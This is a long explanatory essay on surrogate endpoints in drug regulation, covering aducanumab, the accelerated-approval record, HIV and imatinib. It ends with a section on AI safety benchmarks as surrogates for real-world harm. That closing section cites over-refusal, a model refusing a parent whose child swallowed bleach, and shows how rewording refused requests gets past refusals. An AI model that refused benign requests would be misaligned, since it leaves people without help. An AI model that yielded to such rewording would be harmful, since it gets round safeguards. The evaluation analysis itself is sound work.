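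Biogen applied for ordinary approval of aducanumab in July 2020. That November, the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers whether the EMERGE trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain, according to *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (Dunn, 2021), a memo to the committee's chair. Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, had told the meeting that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy".

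The advisers had worked from a briefing document written jointly by the FDA and Biogen. The FDA's statisticians, who doubted the evidence, saw a draft only two or three days before their comments were due. An internal FDA review later judged that a joint document was inappropriate when the agency's staff disagreed so much, although it found nothing improper in the earlier contacts with Biogen.

On 7 April 2021 a council of senior FDA experts also responded unfavourably to ordinary approval. The agency seriously considered accelerated approval only after that. At a meeting on 26 April, the head of the FDA's drug centre and several other senior officials supported it. The director of biostatistics dissented, arguing that the evidence was insufficient for any type of approval. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June, without asking either the outside advisers or the internal council whether amyloid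 was an acceptable surrogate.

Three of the FDA's outside advisers resigned within weeks. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had enrolled only early-stage patients. The FDA narrowed the label a month later.

Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year and had calculated that it could cost Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, $12 billion in a single year. Several large hospitals and insurers refused to use or pay for it, and sales in 2021 came to $3 million. Biogen halved the price, but in April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies.

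The House committees concluded that the review was "rife with irregularities". According to Good Morning America, the FDA replied that it had based its decision on a scientific evaluation of the data and was already making changes in line with the recommendations.

The FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to finish the confirmatory trial, ENVISION. In January 2024 the company announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial before it had produced a result. Biogen said it wanted to put the money into other Alzheimer's drugs and that the decision was not based on safety or efficacy. Nobody has since tested whether the benefit in EMERGE was real.

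### The FDA's argument

Dunn and colleagues, all senior FDA officials, agreed with the advisers that the trials alone did not convincingly show a benefit. Their argument for accelerated approval went roughly as follows:

1. Alzheimer's is a serious disease, and the existing drugs only relieve symptoms.
2. Aducanumab clearly removed plaque in all three of its main studies.
3. In those studies, patients' decline generally slowed more where the drug removed more plaque.
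4. Published results for other antibodies showed a similar relationship, and the antibodies that had failed removed little plaque or none.
5. Plaque removal is therefore reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

Supporters of the approval stressed that the law requires a reasonable likelihood of benefit, not certainty. Patients had told the FDA that they would accept some uncertainty to get treatment earlier, and brain function lost during a delay would not come back. On the day of the approval, Cavazzoni acknowledged "residual uncertainties" about the benefit in *FDA’s Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*.

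Critics accepted that the disease was serious and that the drug removed plaque, but they disputed that removing plaque was likely to help. The high-dose group in ENGAGE lost more plaque than the low-dose group but did worse. In its published analysis of aducanumab, Biogen found that greater plaque removal was associated with greater benefit, but it left out this high-dose group, which fitted that pattern worst.

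The evidence from other antibodies was thin. In lecanemab's phase 2 trial, plaque removal and slower decline had a correlation of 0.80 across the five dose groups, but with so few groups, chance would produce a correlation that strong about one time in ten. Donanemab's phase 2 trial tested a single dose, so it could not compare doses. A few months before the approval, Ackley and colleagues had pooled 14 trials and concluded that reducing amyloid did not substantially improve cognition. Another team later corrected inconsistencies in that data, added newer trials and found that removing amyloid did slow decline, but the FDA did not have that result when it approved aducanumab in June 2021.

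The FDA reasonably argued that the failed antibodies had removed too little plaque to test whether removing it helps. That answers one objection to the amyloid hypothesis, but it is not evidence that a stronger drug would work.

Three years before the approval, the FDA's draft guidance *Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2018), which listed Dunn as a contact, found "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that a drug's effect on Alzheimer's biomarkers was reasonably likely to predict benefit. The House committees quoted this against the approval. The sentence comes from a section on people with no symptoms, whereas aducanumab's patients already had them, so the FDA did not contradict itself outright. The agency still needed to explain what had changed since 2018, and most of the evidence it could cite came from a few small trials.

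The most serious problem is that two large trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, had already directly measured how patients fared over 18 months, so the FDA did not need a surrogate to find that out. Dunn and colleagues counted EMERGE as support for the surrogate, but ENGAGE was just as large and relevant.

The evidence available in 2021 did not justify the approval. A regulator could reasonably have thought that the drug might work, and "reasonably likely" is a loose enough standard that the decision was probably lawful. But the better response to two conflicting trials was a third trial at the full dose before approval. Instead, the FDA approved the drug first and allowed eight years for that trial.

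### What later trials found

Three other antibodies that remove a lot of plaque have since completed large trials. The table shows how much patients' CDR-SB scores worsened.

| Drug and trial | Length | Placebo | Drug | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab, CLARITY AD | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.21 | −0.45 (−0.67 to −0.23) |
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | 76 weeks | 2.42 | 1.72 | −0.70 (−0.95 to −0.45) |
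| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE I | 116 weeks | 3.65 | 3.35 | −0.31 (−0.66 to 0.05) |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE II | 116 weeks | 3.01 | 2.82 | −0.19 (−0.55 to 0.17) |

Lecanemab slowed decline by 27 percent and donanemab by 29 percent. The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023, again because it removed amyloid, but this time results from a successful outcome trial were already available. The agency granted lecanemab traditional approval that July and approved donanemab in July 2024. European regulators at first refused both drugs because of their limited effect and side effects, then authorised them after re-examining them.

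Donanemab removed more plaque than lecanemab and also had the larger clinical effect. *Clinical amyloid and tau positron emission tomography imaging in Alzheimer's disease* gives the reduction as about 55 centiloids for lecanemab and, in an earlier trial, more than 80 for donanemab. Gantenerumab fits this pattern less well, because it removed about as much plaque as lecanemab, though more slowly, and neither of its trials showed a clear benefit. *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) treats it as a case of plaque removal without clinical efficacy. Chen and colleagues reply that the two trials show a significant benefit when pooled. The confidence intervals in both trials include zero as well as an effect as large as lecanemab's, so they favour neither side.

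### Is amyloid now a good surrogate?

The most thorough test so far comes from Ren, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs*. They applied Daniels and Hughes's model, the straight line through the results of many trials, to 23 trials of seven antibodies. One of the researchers works for Roche, which developed gantenerumab. The fitted line was

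effect on CDR-SB = −0.03 + 1.41 × effect on plaque (in SUVR)

Negative numbers mean less worsening and less plaque. The intercept is close to zero, the slope is clearly positive (interval 0.60 to 2.21), and the remaining variance between trials is only 0.02. By Daniels and Hughes's criteria, plaque reduction is a strong trial-level surrogate.

For aducanumab, the line predicts a benefit of 0.42 points in EMERGE and 0.36 in ENGAGE. The EMERGE result was very close to its prediction, while the ENGAGE result differed by almost 0.4 points. This is a lenient check, because the line was fitted partly to these two trials.

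The same figures give a rough surrogate threshold effect, the smallest plaque reduction that predicts any benefit. With a variance of 0.02, an antibody has to lower SUVR by about 0.18. But the variance could be as high as 0.05, which would raise the threshold to about 0.29, a larger reduction than aducanumab achieved in either trial. Uncertainty about the slope would raise it further. So even with four more years of data, aducanumab's effect on plaque does not reliably predict that it helps patients.

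Ren and colleagues' other results are weaker. They had too few trials to establish a relationship for any antibody analysed separately. When they also used data from the other antibodies to inform each estimate, they found a moderate relationship only for aducanumab and lecanemab. Amyloid was also a weak surrogate for the ADAS-Cog, a common test of memory and thinking, and they found no evidence that it worked for another, the Mini Mental State Examination. They suggest this may be because the Mini Mental State Examination is too insensitive and fewer trials reported it. A surrogate that predicts one rating scale much better than others needs more support before regulators treat it as validated.

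Chen and colleagues looked only at the newer antibodies and found a correlation of 0.78 between plaque removal and slower decline, or 0.84 without the high-dose group in ENGAGE. But they still leave open whether amyloid will become a fully validated surrogate.

In April 2026, Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, reached a much more negative conclusion in *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*. It pooled 17 trials with 20,342 participants and called the antibodies' effect on cognition and dementia severity after 18 months "trivial". It also concluded that successful amyloid removal did not seem to be associated with a meaningful benefit. Brain swelling affected 119 of every 1,000 people on the antibodies and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo.

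Critics objected that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or been withdrawn (*Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field*, Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). They are right that this matters for the surrogate, because averaging antibodies that remove almost no plaque with antibodies that remove most of it shows how well the average antibody works, but not whether removing more plaque helps more. Ren and colleagues' method is designed to test that.

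### Do patients notice the difference?

Cochrane's other point, that the benefit is very small, does not depend on the failed drugs. Lecanemab's advantage of 0.45 points is slightly less than the difference between no impairment and "very mild" impairment in one of the six areas of the CDR-SB. A commonly cited estimate is that clinicians consider a patient's decline meaningful when it reaches about 1 point in mild cognitive impairment, or 1.6 points in mild dementia. The benefits of lecanemab and donanemab are both smaller than 1 point.

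Supporters reply that those thresholds were meant for change in one person, not the average difference between two groups. They prefer to express the benefit as time. If decline is steady, patients on placebo in CLARITY AD took about 13 months to worsen as much as patients on lecanemab did in 18, a delay of about five months. The same calculation gives a similar delay for donanemab. The Alzheimer's Association's Maria Carrillo told HealthDay that the slowing is "clinically meaningful" and that patients in ordinary care do about as well as those in the trials.

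A five-month delay at an early stage could matter a great deal to some families, while others may not think it worth regular infusions, repeated scans and a risk of brain swelling. The long-term benefit depends largely on whether the gap between treated and untreated patients keeps widening after 18 months. If the drugs permanently slow the disease by a quarter, patients could gain years, but if they only postpone it once, the benefit stays at a few months. The placebo-controlled periods of these trials were too short to show which is true.

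The surrogate has therefore gained support since 2021. Removing a lot of plaque usually goes with slightly slower decline, at least on the CDR-SB. No one could show this when the FDA approved aducanumab. The agency's revised draft guidance now explicitly allows a reduction in amyloid to support accelerated approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA Updates Use of Biomarkers in Draft Guidelines for Alzheimer’s Drug Development*. Companies are now testing these antibodies in people who have plaque but no symptoms. Amyloid would be most useful as a surrogate in those people, because they may take many years to decline. But the trials that support this surrogate enrolled patients who already had symptoms, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that using it earlier in the disease will require further research.

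## How often do approvals based on surrogates turn out to be justified?

Encainide, rosiglitazone and aducanumab are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often surrogates mislead. The best figures come from accelerated approval, because companies must run a confirmatory trial and the FDA publishes the outcome of each approval. The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 such approvals up to June 2025, most of them for cancer. In the main studies, about 60 percent of the cancer approvals have become traditional approvals, but trials have shown longer survival for only 20 to 30 percent.

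### The main counts

These studies count indications, which are the approved uses of a drug. One drug can have many: the cancer drug pembrolizumab has had more than a dozen under accelerated approval alone.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 cancer indications for more than five years after they received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. The FDA had converted 63 percent to traditional approval, 22 percent had been withdrawn, and 15 percent were unresolved, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024). Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 43 percent of the indications.

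The other 57 percent includes indications whose trials were unfinished. Trials had shown that the drug helped patients live longer or better in 20 of the 46 indications. They had not shown this in 19, and seven were unresolved. So about half of the indications with an answer had shown a benefit. But the FDA had converted 29 to traditional approval, at least nine of them without evidence that patients lived longer or better.

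*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 166 cancer indications from the start of the pathway up to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them to full approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were unresolved. Among the settled cases, 77 percent had succeeded by the FDA's standard. That rate is probably too high, because the best drugs tend to be settled first. Drugs that extended survival took a median of 2.2 years to convert, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. Depending on the 34 unresolved cases, the final conversion rate could be from 61 to 82 percent.

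In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) reviewed the survival evidence available in November 2024 for 90 cancer indications from 2012 to 2020. Randomised trials had shown a survival benefit for 27 and none for 30. The effect on survival was unknown for the other 33, often because the only trial had no comparison group or had not run for long enough.

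Less evidence is available outside cancer. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* describes a study of 50 non-cancer accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2024, twelve of them for vaccines. More than half were still unresolved, but many were recent.

| Study | Approvals counted | Converted | Withdrawn | Unresolved | Patient benefit shown, as a share of all approvals |
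|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46, cancer | 63% | 22% | 15% | 43% (survival or quality of life) |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166, cancer | 61% | 18% | 20% | 20% (survival) |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, cancer | 57% | 18% | 26% | 30% (survival) |
| AJMC | 50, other diseases | 38% | 6% | 56% | 18% (conversions based on clinical outcomes) |

The three cancer studies overlap, so their agreement on conversions is no surprise.

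They also leave out most of the cancer approvals that rest on surrogates. A July 2026 study in *JAMA* found that most adult cancer approvals over the past two decades were regular approvals that expanded a drug's use based on a surrogate, according to *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Regular approval generally requires no confirmatory trial, so nobody can calculate a comparable failure rate for this larger group.

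A drug's success in one cancer doesn't guarantee that its approval for another will prove justified. Nivolumab and pembrolizumab, which extended many lives in melanoma and lung cancer, account for four of the 31 withdrawn cancer indications listed in the FDA's *Withdrawn*. In liver cancer, nivolumab shrank tumours in 14 percent of patients, but a later trial against an older drug was negative (Jamal, Sahvan and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs*).

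### Why the FDA and its critics report different rates

FDA staff reviewed the first 25 years of accelerated approval in cancer and found that more than half the indications had a confirmed benefit, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*. Outside researchers, including Aaron Kesselheim, then reviewed the same 93 indications and found that confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for only 19 (20 percent).

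The two groups counted different things. The FDA treats a benefit as confirmed when the company has met the agency's requirement, which can often be met with a trial that measures a surrogate. Liu and colleagues found that 48 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2023 had been converted to regular approval. Of these conversions, 40 percent were based on survival and 44 percent on progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. Most of the rest were based on tumour shrinkage, and one was granted although the confirmatory trial was negative.

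Progression-free survival is usually a better guide than tumour shrinkage, but it can still mislead. In three trials in neuroendocrine tumours, everolimus delayed progression without extending life. Jamal and colleagues suggest that part of the delay may have been an artefact. About 35 percent of patients on everolimus left the analysis before a scan showed growth, compared with 20 percent of the other patients. If side effects caused patients who were about to get worse to leave, the drug would look better than it was.

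Defenders of the FDA think the critics apply the wrong test. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* argues that the missing survival data should surprise nobody, because the FDA often had not asked companies to measure survival. This is a fair defence of the companies, but it doesn't show that the surrogates predicted anything. The critics' figures are more useful for that question, although survival alone is too strict a test, since a drug may spare patients pain or disability without prolonging their lives.

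### Why a confirmatory trial may measure another surrogate

For 23 of 38 drugs examined in *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main measure. One practical reason is that a survival trial in a slow cancer can take a decade. Another is that patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug once their tumours grow, which narrows any difference in survival. They may also receive several other treatments that affect how long they live.

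If a confirmatory trial doesn't measure clinical outcomes, probably no later trial will. Ian Liu told RAPS that once the FDA has converted an accelerated approval to a regular one, it cannot ask for more trials, and the company has little incentive to study clinical outcomes because the result could be negative.

A second surrogate can add information if it is closer to the outcome than the first, or if the trial shows that the effect lasts. Repeating the original measurement adds much less, because the drug's effect on the surrogate was already the best-established part of the evidence. Outside cancer, ten of the 19 conversions were based on surrogates, and for seven of the 19 products the endpoint was the same as in the original approval.

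The confirmatory trial may also enrol different patients, often at an earlier stage of treatment than the approved use, according to the FDA's *Project Confirm*. Patients who can already get a drug are hard to recruit, as some AIDS activists had feared. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), the approved use changed in 62 percent of conversions to regular approval, most often to an earlier stage of treatment. A positive result can bring the drug to more people, but a negative one leaves doctors unsure whether the drug helps the patients for whom the FDA first approved it.

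### Viral load: a surrogate that worked

The pathway's clearest success came in HIV, the disease that prompted it. In the mid-1990s, laboratories began measuring viral load, the amount of HIV genetic material in the blood. The FDA granted accelerated approval to indinavir, one of the first protease inhibitors, in March 1996 because it lowered viral load and raised CD4 counts.

A trial with 1,156 patients confirmed the benefit within a year. Of the patients who took indinavir with two older drugs, 6 percent developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 percent of those who took only the older drugs. US deaths from HIV fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997. Accelerated approval doesn't explain the whole fall, since the drugs would have reached patients eventually, but many more people would have died if they had arrived a year later.

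Researchers then pooled the HIV trials and found that larger and longer-lasting falls in viral load were associated with fewer cases of AIDS and fewer deaths. The FDA came to accept that a reduction over about 24 weeks could support accelerated approval and that one lasting about 48 weeks could support traditional approval. A second trial of the same surrogate was informative in this case because HIV often becomes resistant to a drug that worked at first.

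Viral load works well as a surrogate because the virus causes the disease and the drugs attack the virus. If a drug stops working, viral load rises again, usually before the patient falls ill. CD4 counts are further from the cause, and they failed as a surrogate for a different kind of treatment. Interleukin-2, a protein that stimulates the immune system, raises CD4 counts without attacking HIV. In a trial with 4,111 patients, those who received it averaged about 160 more CD4 cells per cubic millimetre than those who did not, but after seven years they had no clear reduction in serious AIDS-related illness or death.

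### Imatinib: a success without a clean survival result

Chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, begins when two chromosomes swap pieces and create a faulty gene. The gene produces a protein that makes white blood cells multiply. Imatinib (Gleevec) blocks the protein. In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients on the higher doses.

In May 2001 the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval for patients with advanced disease or for whom the older drug interferon had failed. The approval was based on normal blood counts and a fall in the share of bone marrow cells with the abnormal chromosome. The trials had no comparison group, but the disease almost never improves like this on its own, so the drug was the only plausible explanation. The cells with the abnormal chromosome are the disease, so a drug that removes most of them is very likely to help.

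A trial of 1,106 newly diagnosed patients then compared imatinib with interferon plus chemotherapy. After 18 months, doctors could find no abnormal chromosomes in 76 percent of the imatinib group and about 15 percent of the comparison group. After ten years, 83 percent of the imatinib group were alive, compared with 79 percent of the comparison group. The gap is small because about two-thirds of the comparison group had switched to imatinib. Before imatinib existed, roughly half of patients died within five or six years of diagnosis, so hardly anyone doubts that it saves lives. But a researcher who counted only randomised trials with a clear survival difference would not count this one as a success.

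Late confirmation is on average a warning sign, as Tibau and colleagues describe it, but slow conversion can mislead in the same way. For example, the FDA granted imatinib accelerated approval for newly diagnosed adults in December 2002 and converted it to regular approval only in May 2009, according to the agency's *Verified Clinical Benefit*.

### How much life has early access saved?

Naci and colleagues tried to measure this for patients on Medicare. They estimated that 178,708 patients received cancer drugs between accelerated approval and the FDA's final decision, or the end of 2020 if that came first. For each indication, they combined the number of patients with survival results from trials, then followed the gains to the end of 2022.

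The total gain was about 76,000 years of life, or an average of five months per patient. Three indications, one in melanoma and two in lung cancer, accounted for 68 percent of it. The estimated gain was zero for 41 of the 90 indications and negative for four. About 45 percent of patients took a drug for an indication in which it extended survival, and 17 percent took one for an indication that later lost its approval.

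Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. Health economists in the United States often treat $100,000 to $150,000 as good value. The cost per year gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. The 31,245 breast cancer patients gained a total of 1,648 years, an average of less than three weeks each.

The model probably undercounts the benefit, because it assumes no gain where survival data are missing, ignores quality of life and stops counting in 2022, when many patients were still alive. It overcounts the benefit when a prescription could have been for several uses, because it assumes the use with the best survival result. It also assumes that without accelerated approval, patients would have waited until the actual date of conversion, but companies would probably have finished their trials sooner if they could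 not sell the drug in the meantime. When Naci and colleagues capped the period of early access at 17 months, the typical length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life fell to about $179,000.

These results are a reasonable argument for accelerated approval, since a few very good drugs can outweigh many useless ones. But keeping the useless ones on the market adds nothing to that benefit. One of the three most valuable indications, for a combination that included pemetrexed, went from accelerated to traditional approval in under eight months.

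### Makena: twelve years from approval to withdrawal

Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate) was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had already had one premature baby. Doctors hoped it would prevent deaths and serious illness in newborns. The FDA approved it on a surrogate, birth before 37 weeks of pregnancy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | In a trial of 463 women, 36% on the drug and 55% on placebo give birth before 37 weeks |
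| 2009 | The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, begins |
| February 2011 | The FDA grants accelerated approval |
| March 2019 | The company announces that PROLONG has failed |
| October 2019 | The FDA's outside advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company goes on to contest it |
| October 2022 | After a three-day hearing, advisers vote 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on sale |
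| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval |

PROLONG enrolled 1,708 women. About 11 percent in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and about 5 percent of babies in each group died or had serious complications. The drug did not improve the surrogate this time, so the Makena case provides little evidence about whether preventing premature birth protects babies. The FDA had relied on a single trial, and the larger PROLONG trial did not replicate its result.

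The manufacturer argued that PROLONG had enrolled the wrong women. Most were from Russia and Ukraine and had a lower risk of premature birth than the Americans in the first trial. The trial recruited largely abroad because Makena had become standard treatment in the United States and few American women would accept a placebo. The objection was plausible, but the FDA found no convincing evidence that the drug worked in higher-risk women either.

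The confirmatory trial was already under way when the FDA approved Makena, but the result still took eight years. Withdrawal took another four years, during which the company could keep selling a drug that had failed its only confirmatory trial.

### Why other failed approvals lasted so long

Companies earn money from a drug while its confirmatory trial continues and may lose the market if the trial fails, so they have little reason to hurry. In the Medicare spending study, the FDA's deadlines allowed a median of about four years for confirmatory trials. Some trials never finish. The maker of infigratinib, a drug for bile duct cancer, gave up the drug's approval because it could not enrol enough patients in the trial, so nobody learned whether the drug worked.

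The FDA was also slow to act. Its list of withdrawals includes gefitinib for lung cancer (approved in 2003, withdrawn in 2012) and celecoxib for preventing polyps in an inherited bowel disorder (approved in 1999, withdrawn in 2012). The FDA acted faster on bevacizumab (Avastin) for breast cancer, which it approved in February 2008 because the drug delayed progression. It revoked that approval in November 2011, after further research showed what Kesselheim, in an interview with Clinical Advances in Hematology & Oncology (2025), called "disappointing overall survival results."

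No accelerated approval for a cancer indication was withdrawn between October 2013 and February 2020. Then the FDA's cancer office began pressing companies to give up "dangling" approvals, those without a confirmed benefit. Citeline's *Two Years In US Accelerated Approval Withdrawals* counts 20 voluntary withdrawals in the two years after December 2020, nearly all for cancer drugs. The low withdrawal counts in older studies therefore partly reflect the FDA's reluctance to act. Liu and colleagues found that the typical time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 for approvals granted between 2013 and 2017.

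Doctors sometimes cut back on a drug before the FDA withdraws its approval. A study described by Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, found that use of several drugs fell after a negative confirmatory trial. A drug can also prove useful after its approval is withdrawn. Belantamab mafodotin, for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, lost its approval in 2023 after it did no better than existing treatment. In late 2025 the FDA approved it again as part of a combination that worked better than standard treatment, according to AACR's *FDA Approvals in Oncology*.

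Some approvals remain in dispute for years. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy because the drug slightly raised levels of a muscle protein. The agency's outside advisers and scientific staff had advised against approval. The FDA later approved three similar drugs based on the same surrogate. The Federation of American Scientists memo says that no completed study has confirmed a clinical benefit for any of them.

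### The 2022 law and what followed

Congress responded in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The act lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and the agency must publish its reasons when it does not require a trial. A company that fails to pursue its trial with due diligence now breaks the law. Before withdrawing an approval, the FDA must now allow a written appeal, a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy, and a period for public comment, instead of the formal hearing that had prolonged the Makena case.

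The FDA first used the new procedure against Pepaxto (melphalan flufenamide), a multiple myeloma drug. It had approved the drug in February 2021, but the confirmatory trial suggested that patients on it died sooner than patients on an older treatment. The company resisted, and the FDA made its final decision to withdraw approval in February 2024. Three years from approval to withdrawal is much better than twelve, but it is still a long time for a drug that may have shortened lives.

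The agency has since described what it expects in a series of draft guidance documents, which do not bind companies:

- **March 2023:** Cancer companies should preferably run randomised trials. One trial can serve for both approvals, with an early surrogate result supporting accelerated approval and longer follow-up verifying the benefit.
- **December 2024:** A general guidance covers the new rules for all diseases, including the withdrawal procedure.
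- **January 2025:** A trial counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, the company's plans make timely completion likely, and enrolment has begun.
- **August 2025:** Randomised cancer trials should check whether a drug shortens survival, even when survival is not the main endpoint.

Richard Pazdur, who then ran the FDA's cancer office, went further than the law required. According to Citeline, he said he would not grant a drug accelerated approval without a trial under way, even if the drug looked safe and effective.

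Tibau and colleagues' figures support starting trials early. Drugs with a trial under way at approval took a median of 2.8 years to convert, compared with 5.6 years for the others. The rule may not cut delays by that much, because companies may start trials earlier for drugs they expect to succeed. An early start also doesn't guarantee a quick finish, as Makena shows, so the requirement for a realistic completion date may matter more.

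It is too early to judge the reforms by outcomes because the first drugs approved under them are only now reaching their deadlines. The FDA is still working through older cases. In March 2026 it converted its May 2016 approval of nivolumab for Hodgkin lymphoma.

### The case for more and better surrogates

The Institute for Progress accepts that weak surrogates have led to the approval of poor drugs, but thinks regulators should respond by validating more good surrogates. Its essay gives the example of progression-free survival, which predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but has little validity as a surrogate in breast cancer, where it supported the approval of bevacizumab. A regulator who knew this in advance could accept the measure for colorectal cancer and reject it for breast cancer.

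There is little evidence on whether effects on surrogates predict effects on patients. The essay cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published a pooled analysis of this question. Of the other 15, only three showed consistently strong associations. The Federation of American Scientists reports a similar result for cancer, where one of 15 FDA validation studies found a strong correlation between the surrogate and survival.

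The FDA asks for much more evidence when someone proposes a new surrogate through its formal qualification programme. In 2013, researchers began trying to qualify bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials. They could use data from trials that companies had already run, but the FDA did not qualify the measure until 19 December 2025. Only four other surrogates were then moving through the programme. Companies can keep using old surrogates because the FDA accepted them before, and few people check whether that acceptance is justified.

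No single company has much reason to pay for validation, because its competitors could use the result for free. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants federal agencies to fund the work and the FDA to publish the evidence for each surrogate, review it every year, and drop surrogates that fail. This is the most persuasive part of the case, because validation studies would both speed up trials that use good surrogates and prevent bad approvals based on poor ones.

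Even a validated surrogate could mislead when applied to a new kind of drug. In a 1990 trial, fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35 percent, but the women who took it had three times as many fractures outside the spine as those on placebo. Fluoride made bone denser without making it stronger. A company testing a drug that alters bone in an unfamiliar way would still need to count fractures.

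## What do AI benchmarks measure in place of real-world harm?

Researchers counted fractures to learn that fluoride weakened bones. There are hardly any cases of the most serious AI misuses to count, so companies test something that comes several steps before the harm. A company that judges a model's danger by how well it answers exam questions makes at least four large inferences, whereas a regulator who approves a blood-pressure drug makes one, from lower blood pressure to fewer strokes.

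### From exam answers to an attack

One risk is that a model helps someone with little scientific training make a biological weapon. The table lists the stages between a typical test and that harm, and what must be true for evidence at one stage to predict the next.

| Stage | Assumption needed to infer the next stage |
|---|---|
| The model answers expert questions | Knowing the facts is enough to plan the work and correct mistakes |
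| The model completes a related task alone | It can pass the skill on to a person who asks poor questions and may misread the answers |
| A volunteer completes a harmless version of the task with the model's help | Someone who wants to cause harm has abilities like the volunteer's, chooses this method and gets past the model's safeguards |
| Someone attempts an attack | The real task is no harder than the harmless one, and neither a lack of materials nor the police stop the attacker |
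| People come to harm | |

Benchmarks of exam questions cover only the top row, but they are popular partly because software can mark thousands of answers in an hour. An uplift study goes beyond that row. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, describes one in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack.

No such study can cover the last two rows. Suppose that N people a year attempt an attack, that each succeeds with probability p, and that a success does an average amount of harm h. The harm a model adds each year is

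N₁p₁h₁ − N₀p₀h₀

where 1 marks the world with the model and 0 the world without it. An uplift study gives a rough idea of how p changes. Say the model doubles it, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and changes nothing else. If two people a year make an attempt, the model adds one successful attack every 500 years. If 200 people do, it adds one every five years. The uplift study would give the same result in both cases.

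Developers mostly use exam questions to rule out danger, reasoning that a model can't teach a subject if it can't answer questions about it. Inferring safety from a low score is safer than inferring danger from a high one, but it requires testers to have drawn out the model's best performance. A model may do badly because the instructions were poor, or because it lacked a search tool that any real user would give it. Once models answer nearly all the questions correctly, the test can no longer rule out danger.

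### From refusals to safety

Companies also test how a model behaves when someone asks for something harmful. A common score is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests in a fixed set that the model declines. Anyone who reads a higher refusal rate as less harm makes a different series of assumptions:

1. The model also refuses the requests that real wrongdoers write, including disguised ones and ones spread over several messages.
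2. A refusal withholds something the person could not easily find elsewhere.
3. The person then gives up, or fails, instead of turning to another model.
4. Without the refusal, the request would have led to harm.

The first assumption can easily fail because people can reword a refused request and try again. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests, and each rewording has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through. Someone who tries 100 rewordings has a 63 percent chance of getting an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, and we can't calculate it from the 99 percent score.

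The fourth assumption fails in ordinary use. A model that refuses every question about poisons will have an excellent refusal rate, but it will also refuse to help a parent whose child has swallowed bleach.

### What 210 safety benchmarks test

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks to see how well they connect to actual harm. Of these, 170 (81 percent) test only risks that researchers already know, with prompts fixed in advance. Typical prompts are questions that might elicit a social stereotype and known "jailbreaks", which trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another 33 search for new ways to trigger a known kind of failure, for instance by using software to alter the prompts. Five cover well-documented weaknesses of machine learning that safety researchers rarely test, such as poor performance on data unlike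 the training data. Only two have designs that could reveal a wholly unexpected behaviour.

Testing for known risks is worthwhile, since a model that fails on an old jailbreak has an obvious problem. But a good score on such a test is weak evidence about anything else. The heart monitors in trials of encainide had the same limitation. Yu and colleagues also found that only about a third of the benchmarks came with a clear statement of what they don't measure.

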